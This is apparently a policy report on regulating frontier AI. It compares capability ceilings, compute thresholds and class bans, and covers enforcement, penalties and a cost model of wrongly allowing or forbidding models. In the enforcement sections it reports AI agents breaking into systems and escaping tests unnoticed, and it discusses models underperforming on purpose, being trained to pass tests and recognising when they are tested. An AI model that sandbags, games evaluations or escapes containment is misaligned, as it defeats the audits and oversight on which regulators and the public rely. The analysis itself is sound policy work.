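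Under the class ban on fentanyl, a small change to the molecule no longer makes a legal drug, so a supplier who wants one has to find a less similar compound. Nitazenes, a chemically different family of synthetic opioids, have since spread, and a few are stronger than fentanyl. They may well have spread for other reasons, and the ban's effect is hard to isolate. But the case shows that widening a class only makes the nearest lawful substitute less similar to the banned product, not necessarily safer.

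Legislators would find it hard to copy the definition for AI. Fentanyl's relatives share a core chemical structure, but a dangerous model and a harmless one may have the same architecture and differ only in their training. The closest equivalent is probably a class defined by training method, such as long-term planners trained by reinforcement learning.

### What developers could build under a compute limit

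Most AI thresholds are based on training computation, so developers can stay under them by getting more capability from less of it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four general ways to do this and proposes a legal remedy for each.

| Approach | Estimated effect | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning: training an existing model further | An extra 15% of computation is enough for a detectable general improvement | Count the extra computation once it exceeds 15% of the original training |
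| Reuse: training a new model with help from an older one | Up to about ten times less training computation | Cover the new model if the older one was over the line, or lower the threshold tenfold |
| Expansion: enlarging a trained model and continuing | 20% to 76% less | Lower the threshold to match the saving |
| More computation at use | About 100 times less, in return for 100 to 1,000 times more computation per request | Convert the excess into an equivalent amount of training and add it |

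All four are ordinary engineering techniques that developers use mainly to save money, so a regulator can't treat them as signs of bad faith. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that Hugging Face's library held more than 80,000 modified versions of one model family, Meta's Llama, so a rule that covered every modification would be impossible to administer. Their 15% cut-off is meant to separate routine adjustments from retraining that is labelled an adjustment.

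The laws differ in how much of this they already cover. The EU's AI Act counts all computation intended to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and probably expansion. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and other material changes. But Pistillo and Villalobos found that the EU's Act didn't cover reuse of an older model that was itself below the threshold, or computation done when a model is used.

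The estimates of these savings are rough. Pistillo and Villalobos say they come from experiments that weren't designed to measure them, and several of those experiments used language models that were small even at the time. The paper also describes fine-tuning as a minor step that often takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. This description is probably out of date, because developers now put much more effort into training after the first stage.

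The remedies also make a compute threshold harder to apply before training starts. A regulator would have to know how the developer made the model and what it was trained on, as well as how much computation customers will use for each request, which nobody can know in advance.

Substitution also depends on whether the law bans training or release. A company could train a model above the limit, keep it in-house, and use it to train a smaller one that it sells. This would be legal under a ban on releasing large models but not under a ban on training them. To enforce a training ban, however, officials would have to find a model that the company had never released.

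Using more computation when a model runs makes every request more expensive. Pistillo and Villalobos think this may make the approach unattractive to companies with millions of customers. I expect the expense to be much less of a deterrent to an attacker, who may need an expensive answer only once.

### How quickly a compute limit loses its meaning

A fixed compute limit weakens as training methods improve, even if nobody tries to stay under it. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a tenfold drop takes log 10 ÷ log *r* years.

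Estimates of *r* vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold fall each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on a single scale, gives about sixfold. Aaron Scher's LessWrong post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines how little computation later developers needed to match an earlier model.

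| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Needed after two years for what once took 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 2.8 × 10²² |

The highest rate describes developers who are catching up and can learn from the leaders' published methods and model outputs. It is therefore a poor guide to how soon somebody could reach a new ability with a tenth of the computation. A law meant to stop an ability from appearing at all should probably assume one of the lower rates, while a law meant to stop it from spreading has to account for the highest rate.

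Data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, show how much more capable models below a fixed compute threshold can become. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, after training that Epoch estimates at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴, little more than a quarter as much. On these estimates, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would cover GPT-4 but not the much stronger Kimi, unless the Commission designated Kimi separately. Grok 4, from the US company xAI, scored 147 and may have taken over 80 times as much computation to train as Kimi, though Epoch labels its figure for Grok speculative.

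Legislators could lower the limit on computation every year, but they would have to guess how quickly the computation needed for a given ability will fall. If they assumed a threefold fall and it was actually sixtyfold, the limit would be 20 times too high after one year. If they lowered the limit too quickly, it would soon ban models that nobody was worried about. A ceiling on measured ability avoids this problem because it applies however little computation the developer used.

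### What users could turn to

Users who lose access to a model can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months.

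The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis that compares public benchmarks with private ones, suggests that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities as of October 2026, when the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

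If a government barred its companies in January from releasing models above some level of cyber capability, and open-weight developers elsewhere kept to their recent pace, anyone could download a comparable model starting sometime between about May and September. Defenders could still use that delay to repair software. The delay might also be longer than the past lag suggests, because developers who learn from the leading models would have less to learn from if those models weren't released. Nobody has a good estimate of how much this would slow them.

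The replacement could be more dangerous than the original. OpenAI blocks most Astra users from creating exploits and can close accounts. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were public but not yet sent to users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Working backwards from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, so this doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is as capable as Astra. But a less capable model may be enough for someone blocked from creating exploits with Astra.

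Control over use is also weaker. *Beyond Training* examines 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use and finds that 15 use technology already in commercial production. But most of that evidence concerns large providers, and a cloud company's checks don't reach a model running on someone's own computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

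Foreign services are the other main replacement. Whether they matter depends on which domestic models remain available. US agencies that have to give up DeepSeek can choose from several American models that are at least as good, so they lose little. If the United States banned its own strongest models, the best remaining ones might be Chinese, and users would then move towards the services that the DeepSeek order treats as a security risk. Blocking those services would require enforcement across borders.

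Most customers probably wouldn't go to such lengths. A law firm or hospital that lost its preferred model would likely use last year's version, much as most Californian shoppers managed without the banned bags. This is less reassuring for catastrophic risks, where a few determined people matter more than the average customer.

### Substitutes worth having

Bans are meant to cause some kinds of substitution. If a ban on superintelligence led companies to build separate systems for predicting protein structures, forecasting the weather and translating documents, people would keep many of the benefits without anyone building a system that outperforms humans at most things. A ban on long-term planning agents would favour models that imitate people or optimise only for outcomes within the current session, which Cohen regards as safer. Limits on autonomous operation would favour agents that stop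 to check with a person.

A model is a good substitute only if it lacks the particular ability or tendency that led legislators to act. Being narrow or small does not guarantee this. A model that can only design pathogens would escape any ban based on breadth, and a small model may have learned a dangerous skill from a large model's outputs. A coding model would qualify if it scored below a ceiling because its developer removed its skill at writing exploits, but not if the developer moved that skill into a separate add-on.

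The bag studies also suggest that a ban is likely to cause trouble where its intended replacements can't do a job the banned product did. In the seven Bay Area shops observed for Taylor's draft, shoppers used about 3.7 plastic bags per transaction without a ban and none with one. Reusable bags rose from 0.15 to about one per transaction and paper bags from 0.04 to 0.5, so most shoppers had found another way to carry their groceries. But they bought more bin bags, because a cloth bag doesn't line a bin. Before banning a class of models, legislators could ask which jobs people use those models for and which of those jobs no permitted system does well. Long, unsupervised programming work would be one to check early, because companies would lose a lot by giving it up and a capable open-weight agent can already do some of it.

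## Enforcement: detection, proof and penalties

A company that depends on a banned kind of model has a reason to keep building it. To stop the company, officials must find the project, show that the law covers it, and act before the model does harm. A court may then have to decide who is to blame. Most of these steps are harder under a capability ceiling than under a compute limit or a ban on a training method, mainly because a model's capabilities become known so late.

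### When officials can first act

Suppose a developer orders chips in January, trains a model from April to July, tests it in August and plans to release it in September. If the law caps computation, officials could object in January, because the chip order and training plan would suggest a run above the cap. If the law forbids a training method, they could act in April, when the developer first uses it. If the law sets a capability ceiling, they would usually have to wait for the test results in August. By then staff may be using the model, and a thief could copy it. Testing unfinished versions could let officials act sooner, perhaps in June, but only if the testers know about the run and look for the right ability.

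In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) calls this delay untenable where a model's abilities could do serious harm or someone could steal it. He proposes that companies notify the government of planned frontier runs, later submit a structured case that each run is acceptably safe, and perhaps eventually wait for approval, as they do for rocket launches. An official reviewing such a plan would have no model to test, and so would have to decide based on the planned computation and forecasts from smaller models.

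The UK draft bans superintelligence and also some of the work that leads to it, such as automated AI research, so the ban applies with less delay.

### Finding the project

European officials have so far relied heavily on developers to report their own problems. OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their summer break-ins before making them public, Foo (2026) reports. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in November that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

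She added that companies sometimes don't seem to know what their own agents are doing. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the attack on Hugging Face, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic found its three break-ins after going back over more than 140,000 test runs. Even with a duty to report, developers can't tell officials what they don't know, and a developer that hasn't tested for an ability may not know its model has it.

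Computing hardware is harder to overlook. Under ControlAI's draft, designated suppliers of AI computing would regularly report to the Home Secretary their total capacity and the share that each large customer uses. Every supplier, designated or not, would have to report any customer it suspected of breaking the law, much as banks report suspicious payments. A supplier would notice a customer renting 30,000 chips for three months, but it wouldn't know what the customer's model had learned. Breaches of a limit on computation would therefore be the easiest for officials to detect.

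Officials who enforce a ban on a training method depend more on insiders, because chips look much the same whether the training they run is banned or allowed. One engineer with a copy of the training code might be enough to prove a violation. Under a capability ceiling, the engineer would need test results, which the company may have avoided producing. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has opened a whistleblower tool and a complaint tool.

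The UK draft would also give whistleblowers immunity from prosecution, but only "under this Part", meaning the part on enforcement. The offences of developing superintelligence and automating AI research are in other parts, so the immunity, read literally, wouldn't cover an engineer who had worked on a forbidden project.

Officials can find products more easily when companies offer them to the public. On 2 December 2026, when the EU's ban on AI-generated intimate images took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of apps that make these images, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Searching an app store won't reveal a model that a company uses only internally.

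### What auditors need in order to check a threshold

Once officials know about a model, they have to show that the rule covers it. If the rule limits compute or bans a method, they can start with training records. If it sets a capability ceiling, they need someone to establish what the model can do, against the wishes of a developer that would lose the model if it scored too high.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that independent auditors need access to a model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. All of these would help enforce a capability ceiling. Internals might reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose, and training records might show that the developer taught it to. Computing records could point to a stronger model that nobody had submitted for testing, and staff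 might know about discarded results.

Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance. The first corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend it for frontier AI in general. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It gives auditors more non-public information and relies less on what the company tells them. They consider the third and fourth levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Only at the fourth could auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

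A ceiling gives developers a strong motive to deceive, so it would need something close to that fourth level. Auditors can't rule out deception about computation either, but they can at least compare a company's records with its chips and electricity bills.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model or the software around it. They propose that findings expire automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

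ControlAI's draft contains an unusual safeguard against companies that train their models to pass the tests. Inspectors could enter business premises, demand access to a system and test it without letting the company watch or keep a copy of the test. The Home Secretary could then publish only general conclusions. This would keep the questions out of the next model's training data, but a defendant facing a long sentence in a criminal trial would want to show that the test was unfair, and would struggle to do so without seeing it.

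### Stopping a project before it does harm

Officials can't wait for a trial if a model may be dangerous now. The UK draft would let the Home Secretary suspend an activity on a reasonable belief that someone has broken the law, or is likely to, and that continuing creates a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. An emergency direction requires less, and the company need not have broken any law. The Home Secretary could order it to stop using a system if one of the listed skills, such as cyberattack, had reached or was approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security. Each direction could last up to six months, and the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament reasons for renewing it.

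The emergency direction depends on a capability threshold. Such a threshold suits an emergency direction better than a criminal charge, because an official acting on a reasonable belief can use imperfect test results and withdraw the direction if the results turn out to be wrong.

The European Commission has weaker powers over models still in development. If a company's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate its model, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. But the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers argue the exemption puts the summer's break-ins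 outside the Act. A Commission official believes the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. Even if the official is right, the Commission could act only after an escape. A ban on developing a class of models would not include the Act's exemption for research, testing and development.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* compares two kinds of enforcement to withholding tax from wages and collecting unpaid tax afterwards. For AI, the equivalent of withholding would be a chip that stops working once a training run reaches a set number of operations, or that needs a licence to continue. Such chips could enforce a compute limit without anyone having to find a violation first. They couldn't enforce a capability ceiling, because a chip can't detect that the model it is training has become good at cyberattacks. The paper acknowledges that mechanisms requiring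 hardware changes, as these would, are not ready to use.

### Intent, recklessness and strict liability

Criminal laws differ in what a prosecutor has to prove about the defendant's state of mind. An offence of intent requires that the defendant meant to do the forbidden thing. An offence of recklessness requires only that the defendant took an unreasonable risk. A strict liability offence, such as speeding, requires only the act itself.

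Intent is fairly easy to prove if the law forbids a training method, since engineers who reward a model for a company's profits over ten years know that they are doing so. It is much harder to prove if the law sets a capability ceiling, because a developer can say that it never expected the model to score so high, and this may well be true. Strict liability would remove that excuse but would also punish a careful company whose model scored higher than it expected. It would encourage developers to stay well below the ceiling, which legislators might welcome, but it would also discourage testing.

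ControlAI's draft covers both intent and "reckless disregard". A developer is reckless if its work carried a substantial risk of producing or helping to produce superintelligence, and it either failed to consider that risk properly or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have.

That test alone would be hard to meet, because experts disagree about how close any project is to superintelligence. The draft therefore makes the case easier for prosecutors to prove in two ways. First, the court presumes a substantial risk if the work led to, or was materially connected with, a material improvement in a listed skill. Second, if the company broke the prescribed safety rules in a way connected with the risk, that establishes recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

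Suppose the British company from the earlier example, whose new model broke into 30% of practice networks, up from 4%, had ignored a rule requiring it to filter hacking material out of its training data. The prosecutor would call an expert to say that the increase was meaningful, then show that the company hadn't filtered the data. The company would have to produce evidence that it wasn't reckless. The prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that the model could overpower the police or the armed forces, as they would if the charge were deploying a superintelligent system.

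This makes the ban much easier to enforce, but it also means that an improvement far short of superintelligence could lead to a charge that carries a life sentence. The court must consider how foreseeable the risk was and whether the company ignored warnings, so conviction wouldn't be automatic.

Employees could be liable too, because the draft treats anyone who participates in the activities behind an offence as having committed it. To avoid liability, an individual must show that they did not intend to take part in such activities, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Even a junior engineer would fail the second test if they had good reason to suspect what the project was for.

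The EU's standard is lower because its penalties are fines rather than prison sentences. The Commission can fine a provider for a negligent breach as well as an intentional one.

### Penalties

| Rule | Maximum for an individual | Maximum for a company | What can happen to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Corrective measures or restriction in the EU |
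| EU ban on AI-generated intimate images | Fine of €35 million | Up to 7% of worldwide turnover | Exclusion from the EU market |
| UK draft ban on superintelligence | Life in prison | £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus daily fines | Forfeiture and destruction |
| US bill, as its sponsors describe it | 20 years in prison | Forced dissolution | Destruction under a new agency's supervision |

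A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million under the EU's rules for general-purpose models and up to the equivalent of €2 billion under the UK draft. The UK court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover, about €2.7 million for this company, for as long as the offence continued. A start-up with no sales could be fined at most £18 million under the UK draft's main penalty, even if it had raised billions from investors for training.

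Fines of this size may not deter a company that expects to avoid conviction. If a forbidden model would earn €10 billion and the chance of conviction is 10%, a fine of €2 billion has an expected cost of €200 million. Prison sentences add a risk that executives can't pass on to shareholders. With mandatory forfeiture, the company would also lose its weights, code, training data and hardware. But the threat of punishment depends on courts still functioning afterwards. It may do little to restrain someone who believes that superintelligence would put its owner beyond the law, or that a rival is about to build it anyway.

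The US bill would punish both violations of the ban and attempts to circumvent it. Its sponsors compare its prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They would subject companies to the "corporate death penalty", which Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI Superintelligence* explains as forcible shutdown and legal dissolution. Sanders and Casar's summary lists no smaller penalty for companies.

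Very severe penalties can make prosecutors reluctant to charge and courts reluctant to convict. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty, so juries often valued the goods at 39. A modern jury might likewise doubt that an improvement was "material" if the defendant faced life in prison. A severe penalty such as dissolving a company is also hard to undo. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its conviction in 2002, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later.

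The UK draft is better placed to avoid this, because life imprisonment is only the maximum sentence and the judge must consider the offender's role, precautions and cooperation. It also has lesser offences that are easier to prove, such as hiding required information, which carries up to two years in prison. Prosecutors would probably use these more often than the main charge. Another lesser offence, ignoring safety rules, needs correcting before it is used, because the clause that sets the fine refers to the wrong subsection.

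Severe penalties also give a company a reason to hide an accident. The draft tries to counter this by requiring the Home Secretary to set up a self-reporting scheme within six months of the law's passage. The scheme would protect people who report unintended results, provided they had taken the prescribed measures. A company that hadn't taken them would still have reason to keep quiet, even though officials might most need to hear from it.

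Destroying a model works best early, while it is still being trained and may exist in only one data centre. After release, it may be on thousands of computers. A rule that takes effect before or during training therefore leaves officials with fewer copies to find, but they may have to destroy a model that nobody has shown to be dangerous. A judge may find that harder to accept than destroying one that has failed a test.

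### What the European Commission has done so far

The European Commission's experience is the best available evidence on enforcement against frontier developers. Before August 2026, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber when EU regulators had no right to examine frontier models. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that, according to a Commission spokesman, the Commission would obtain access to Anthropic's Mythos, "if needed", once its powers began.

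The Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require changes and impose fines since 2 August (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had reported on the requests by 26 August.

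Officials sent one set of questions to developers of the most advanced models, covering security, outside testing and the monitoring of models on the market. They sent the other, on copyright and training data, to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data. Officials could see from public sources that those summaries were missing, but it takes far more work to establish whether a company's security is good enough.

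Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission had found the documents they supplied voluntarily insufficient. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, it sent both companies further questions on 6 November about how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them, what had happened in Europe and how the companies had changed their practices. Virkkunen said that the first steps are always requests for information and that formal investigations remain possible.

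According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission was still gathering information in late November and had not publicly found a breach or imposed a fine. In an open letter that Uuk also describes, three civil society groups, joined by Stuart Russell and others, asked EU leaders to use the stronger powers. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check companies' computation and test results.

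Four months is too short a time to judge a new regulator, but the AI Office's size is a concern. It has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. A capability ceiling would increase the need for technical staff, because officials would have to repeat difficult tests themselves instead of reading reports of them.

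### What inspectors can see from abroad

National laws have limited reach. Under ControlAI's draft, a developer commits no offence through work done wholly outside the UK. It does cover a project if a substantial part of the technical, computational or organisational steps takes place in the UK, so a company that ran its training abroad but managed it from London might still be liable.

A government can look for chip purchases, new data centres and large electricity demands to find out whether another country is breaking an agreement. Belfield thinks AI is easier to monitor than nuclear technology in one respect. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers.

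How much there is to detect depends on the compute limit. The figures below are rough calculations for a 90-day training run. They assume chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and drawing 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment.

| Limit on training computation | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days | Electrical power |
|---|---|---|
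| 10²⁴ operations | About 320 | 0.45 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ operations | About 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ operations | About 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ operations | About 320,000 | 450 megawatts |

A foreign government would almost certainly notice a site with 320,000 chips, but 320 chips would fit in an ordinary commercial building. The proposed treaties with the strictest limits would therefore be the hardest to verify. Negotiators would have to keep lowering any limit as training methods improved, which would make violations harder to detect.

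A large data centre isn't proof of a violation either, because its operator can use the same chips to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about what it is computing.

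Neither a model's ability nor its training method is visible from outside. A ban on a training method is relatively easy to enforce at home, where inspectors can read the training records, but nearly as hard to verify abroad as a capability ceiling. A foreign government would have to let inspectors see its companies' most valuable code. By contrast, anyone with satellite images could help enforce a ban on new data centres, such as the one in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. But that ban would cover every use of the buildings, and most of those uses have nothing to do with dangerous models.

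Researchers who propose international verification are only moderately confident that it would work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that credible mechanisms exist, including chip registries and identity checks on buyers, but doesn't assume that governments have the will or the institutions to use them. Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build. He also says his case would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for computation (as they already are doing), or if developers learned to spread a training run across many sites.

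## The costs of wrongly allowing and wrongly forbidding

Even if everyone obeyed the law, a regulator could still make two kinds of mistake: allowing a dangerous model or forbidding a safe one. A capability ceiling risks both, because no test is perfect. A class prohibition keeps out every model it covers, whether dangerous or safe. Which rule is better depends on how often each mistake happens and how much harm it does.

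### A small decision model

The model below is this report's own, and its inputs are invented. It compares a ceiling and a ban for the same class of AI models, using five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that a model in the class is dangerous.
- *H* is the harm if a dangerous model is released.
- *B* is the benefit lost if a safe model is barred.
- *s* is the test's sensitivity, the share of dangerous models it catches.
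- *c* is the test's specificity, the share of safe models it clears.

A ban gives up the benefit of every safe model, so its expected cost per model is (1 − *p*)*B*. A ceiling lets through the dangerous models that the test misses and bars the safe ones that wrongly fail, so its expected cost is *p*(1 − *s*)*H* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*B*. The ban is cheaper when

1 − *s* > *c*(1 − *p*)*B* ÷ (*pH*)

The left side is the share of dangerous models that the test misses, and the right side is the largest share it can miss before the ceiling causes greater losses than the other rule.

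Suppose that *p* is 5% and *c* is 90%. Of 1,000 models, 50 are then dangerous and 950 are safe. The ban bars all the safe models, a loss of 950*B*. The ceiling wrongly bars 95 of them, a loss of 95*B*, plus *H* for each dangerous model it lets through. The ceiling therefore does better than the ban if the harm from those dangerous models totals less than 855*B*.

| Harm from a dangerous model | The ban is cheaper unless the test catches more than | Misses the ceiling can afford, out of 50 |
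|---|---|---|
| 1,000*B* | 98.3% | 0 |
| 100*B* | 82.9% | 8 |
| 20*B* | 14.5% | 42 |

If the harm from wrongly allowing a model is 1,000 times the benefit lost by wrongly forbidding one, a single dangerous model that the test misses outweighs the capability ceiling's whole advantage, so the test has to be nearly perfect. If the harm is only 100 times the benefit, a good but fallible test is enough.

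At 20 times, a test that catches 15% of dangerous models and fails 10% of safe ones beats the ban, even though it is hardly better than choosing at random. This is because the ban is only slightly better than releasing every model. Releasing all 1,000 models would mean a loss of 1,000*B*, and banning them all would mean a loss of 950*B*.

### When substitutes bring back some of the danger

Both rules do less good if people turn to substitutes that are also dangerous. Let *L* be the share of the excluded danger that returns through these substitutes. The left side of the formula becomes (1 − *s*)(1 − *L*), because keeping out a dangerous model then prevents only part of its harm.

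If half the danger returns and *H* is 1,000*B*, the ban leads to smaller losses unless the test catches more than 96.6% of dangerous models, down from 98.3%. The ceiling is now better than the ban even if the test misses one dangerous model in 50. When *H* is 100*B*, the required catch rate falls from 82.9% to 65.8%, and when *H* is 20*B*, the ceiling leads to smaller losses however bad the test is.

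This assumes the two rules leak equally. If half the danger returned under the ban but only 40% under the ceiling, the figure at 1,000*B* would fall to about 80.5%. So a small difference in leakage between the rules can matter more than a large amount of leakage they share. A ban might leak more because it also removes the safe models, which sends more customers and money to developers the law can't reach. But a ceiling encourages developers to build just below it, so the ceiling could leak more instead.

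### Inputs that nobody can measure

The model's results are precise only because its inputs are. If *H* is 1,000*B* and *p* is 1% instead of 5%, the required sensitivity falls from 98.3% to 91.1%. If *p* is 0.1%, it falls to 10.1%. Yet Koessler and colleagues describe estimates of AI risk as "still highly unreliable", and estimates from experts who study the same systems can easily differ by more than a factor of 50.

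*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) discusses what regulators can do when they can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. One option is breakeven analysis, which means checking whether the decision would be the same everywhere in the plausible range. Suppose officials agree only that *p* is between 1% and 10% and that *H* is at least 1,000*B*. Even if *p* is 1%, the ceiling is better than the ban only if its test catches at least 91.1% of dangerous models. If nobody believes that the test catches more than 80%, the ban has the lower expected loss throughout the range, and officials don't have to agree on a number.

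Breakeven analysis fails when the range of possible costs and benefits is too wide. Sunstein's example is a technology whose costs could range from zero to human extinction and whose benefits could range from zero to trillions of dollars. Treating every outcome as equally likely would produce an answer, but he calls that assumption essentially arbitrary.

The test's sensitivity is hard to establish too. To show with 95% confidence that a test catches more than 98.3% of dangerous models, testers would have to try it on about 175 models known to be dangerous and miss none. Showing that it catches more than 82.9% would take about 16. Researchers can train models to be dangerous on purpose, but a test that catches those may miss dangers that arise by accident. Sensitivity may also be lowest for the most capable models, which are better at recognising when they are being tested. If a test caught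 99% of dangerous models among weaker systems and 80% among the strongest, then at 1,000*B* the ceiling would lead to smaller losses than the ban for the weaker systems, but larger losses for the strongest.

The model also adds up harms and benefits regardless of who bears or receives them. Koessler and colleagues note that limits on estimated risk draw mostly on the ethical principle of utility, and that principles such as fairness and human rights can lead to different limits. US oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits near schools and hospitals. A catastrophe from an AI system could kill people who never used it and had no say in its release, while much of the benefit would go to the developer and its customers. Someone who objects to that might prefer a ban even where a ceiling gives a better total.

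### What a wrong ban forgoes

The loss from wrongly forbidding a model, *B*, may be much larger than the developer's lost sales. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will die without some great advance in medicine. He counts only effects on people who already exist (a "person-affecting" view) and concludes that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

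If people would otherwise live another 40 years, and a superintelligence that went well would let them live another 400, then building it raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 90%. The harm *H* is then only 40 years of life per person, compared with a benefit *B* of 360. Anyone who also counts future generations will put *H* far higher, because extinction would prevent their lives as well. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, rejects Bostrom's mostly favourable view of rushing ahead and calls such a position abhorrent in present circumstances. This disagreement is partly about whose lives count, so better tests wouldn't resolve it.

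The case for speed is weaker against a short ban than a permanent one, because a two-year ban would keep superintelligence from saving lives for two years rather than forever. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom himself finds that in many cases the best strategy is to move quickly to a highly capable system and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

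A ban can also deprive people of protection that AI might have provided against other dangers. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) argues that delaying superintelligence gives researchers more time to make it safe, but leaves humanity exposed for longer to risks that superintelligence might have reduced, such as those from engineered organisms. He concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if AI is a large part of it and raise it if AI is a small part. He also warns that delay could increase the risk from AI if computing capacity builds up in the meantime and then allows a sudden jump in capability, a problem known as a "hardware overhang".

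Even small effects of this kind can greatly change the decision model's result. Suppose that *H* is 1,000*B* and that each safe model would lower the chance of some other, equally bad catastrophe by one percentage point. That protection is worth 10*B*, so barring a safe model now loses 11*B*. The sensitivity at which the ceiling becomes the better option falls from 98.3% to 81.2%. Supporters of a ban therefore can't rely only on how bad extinction would be, because a safe model might also help prevent it.

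### Precaution and its main objection

The precautionary principle, which comes in weaker and stronger forms, is supposed to help when the numbers are missing. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment says that where serious or irreversible damage is threatened, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, considers weak versions like this sensible. Under such a version, a developer could not defeat a proposed AI law merely by arguing that the danger was unproven, but the government would still have to show that the law was worth its cost.

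The 1998 Wingspread Declaration, by a group that included scientists, officials and environmental activists, states a strong version of the precautionary principle. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that a strong principle forbids every option, including regulation, because every option creates some risk. Applied to AI, it would forbid releasing a model that might help attackers break into hospitals' computers, but it would also forbid banning the model, because the hospitals might need it to find the flaws first.

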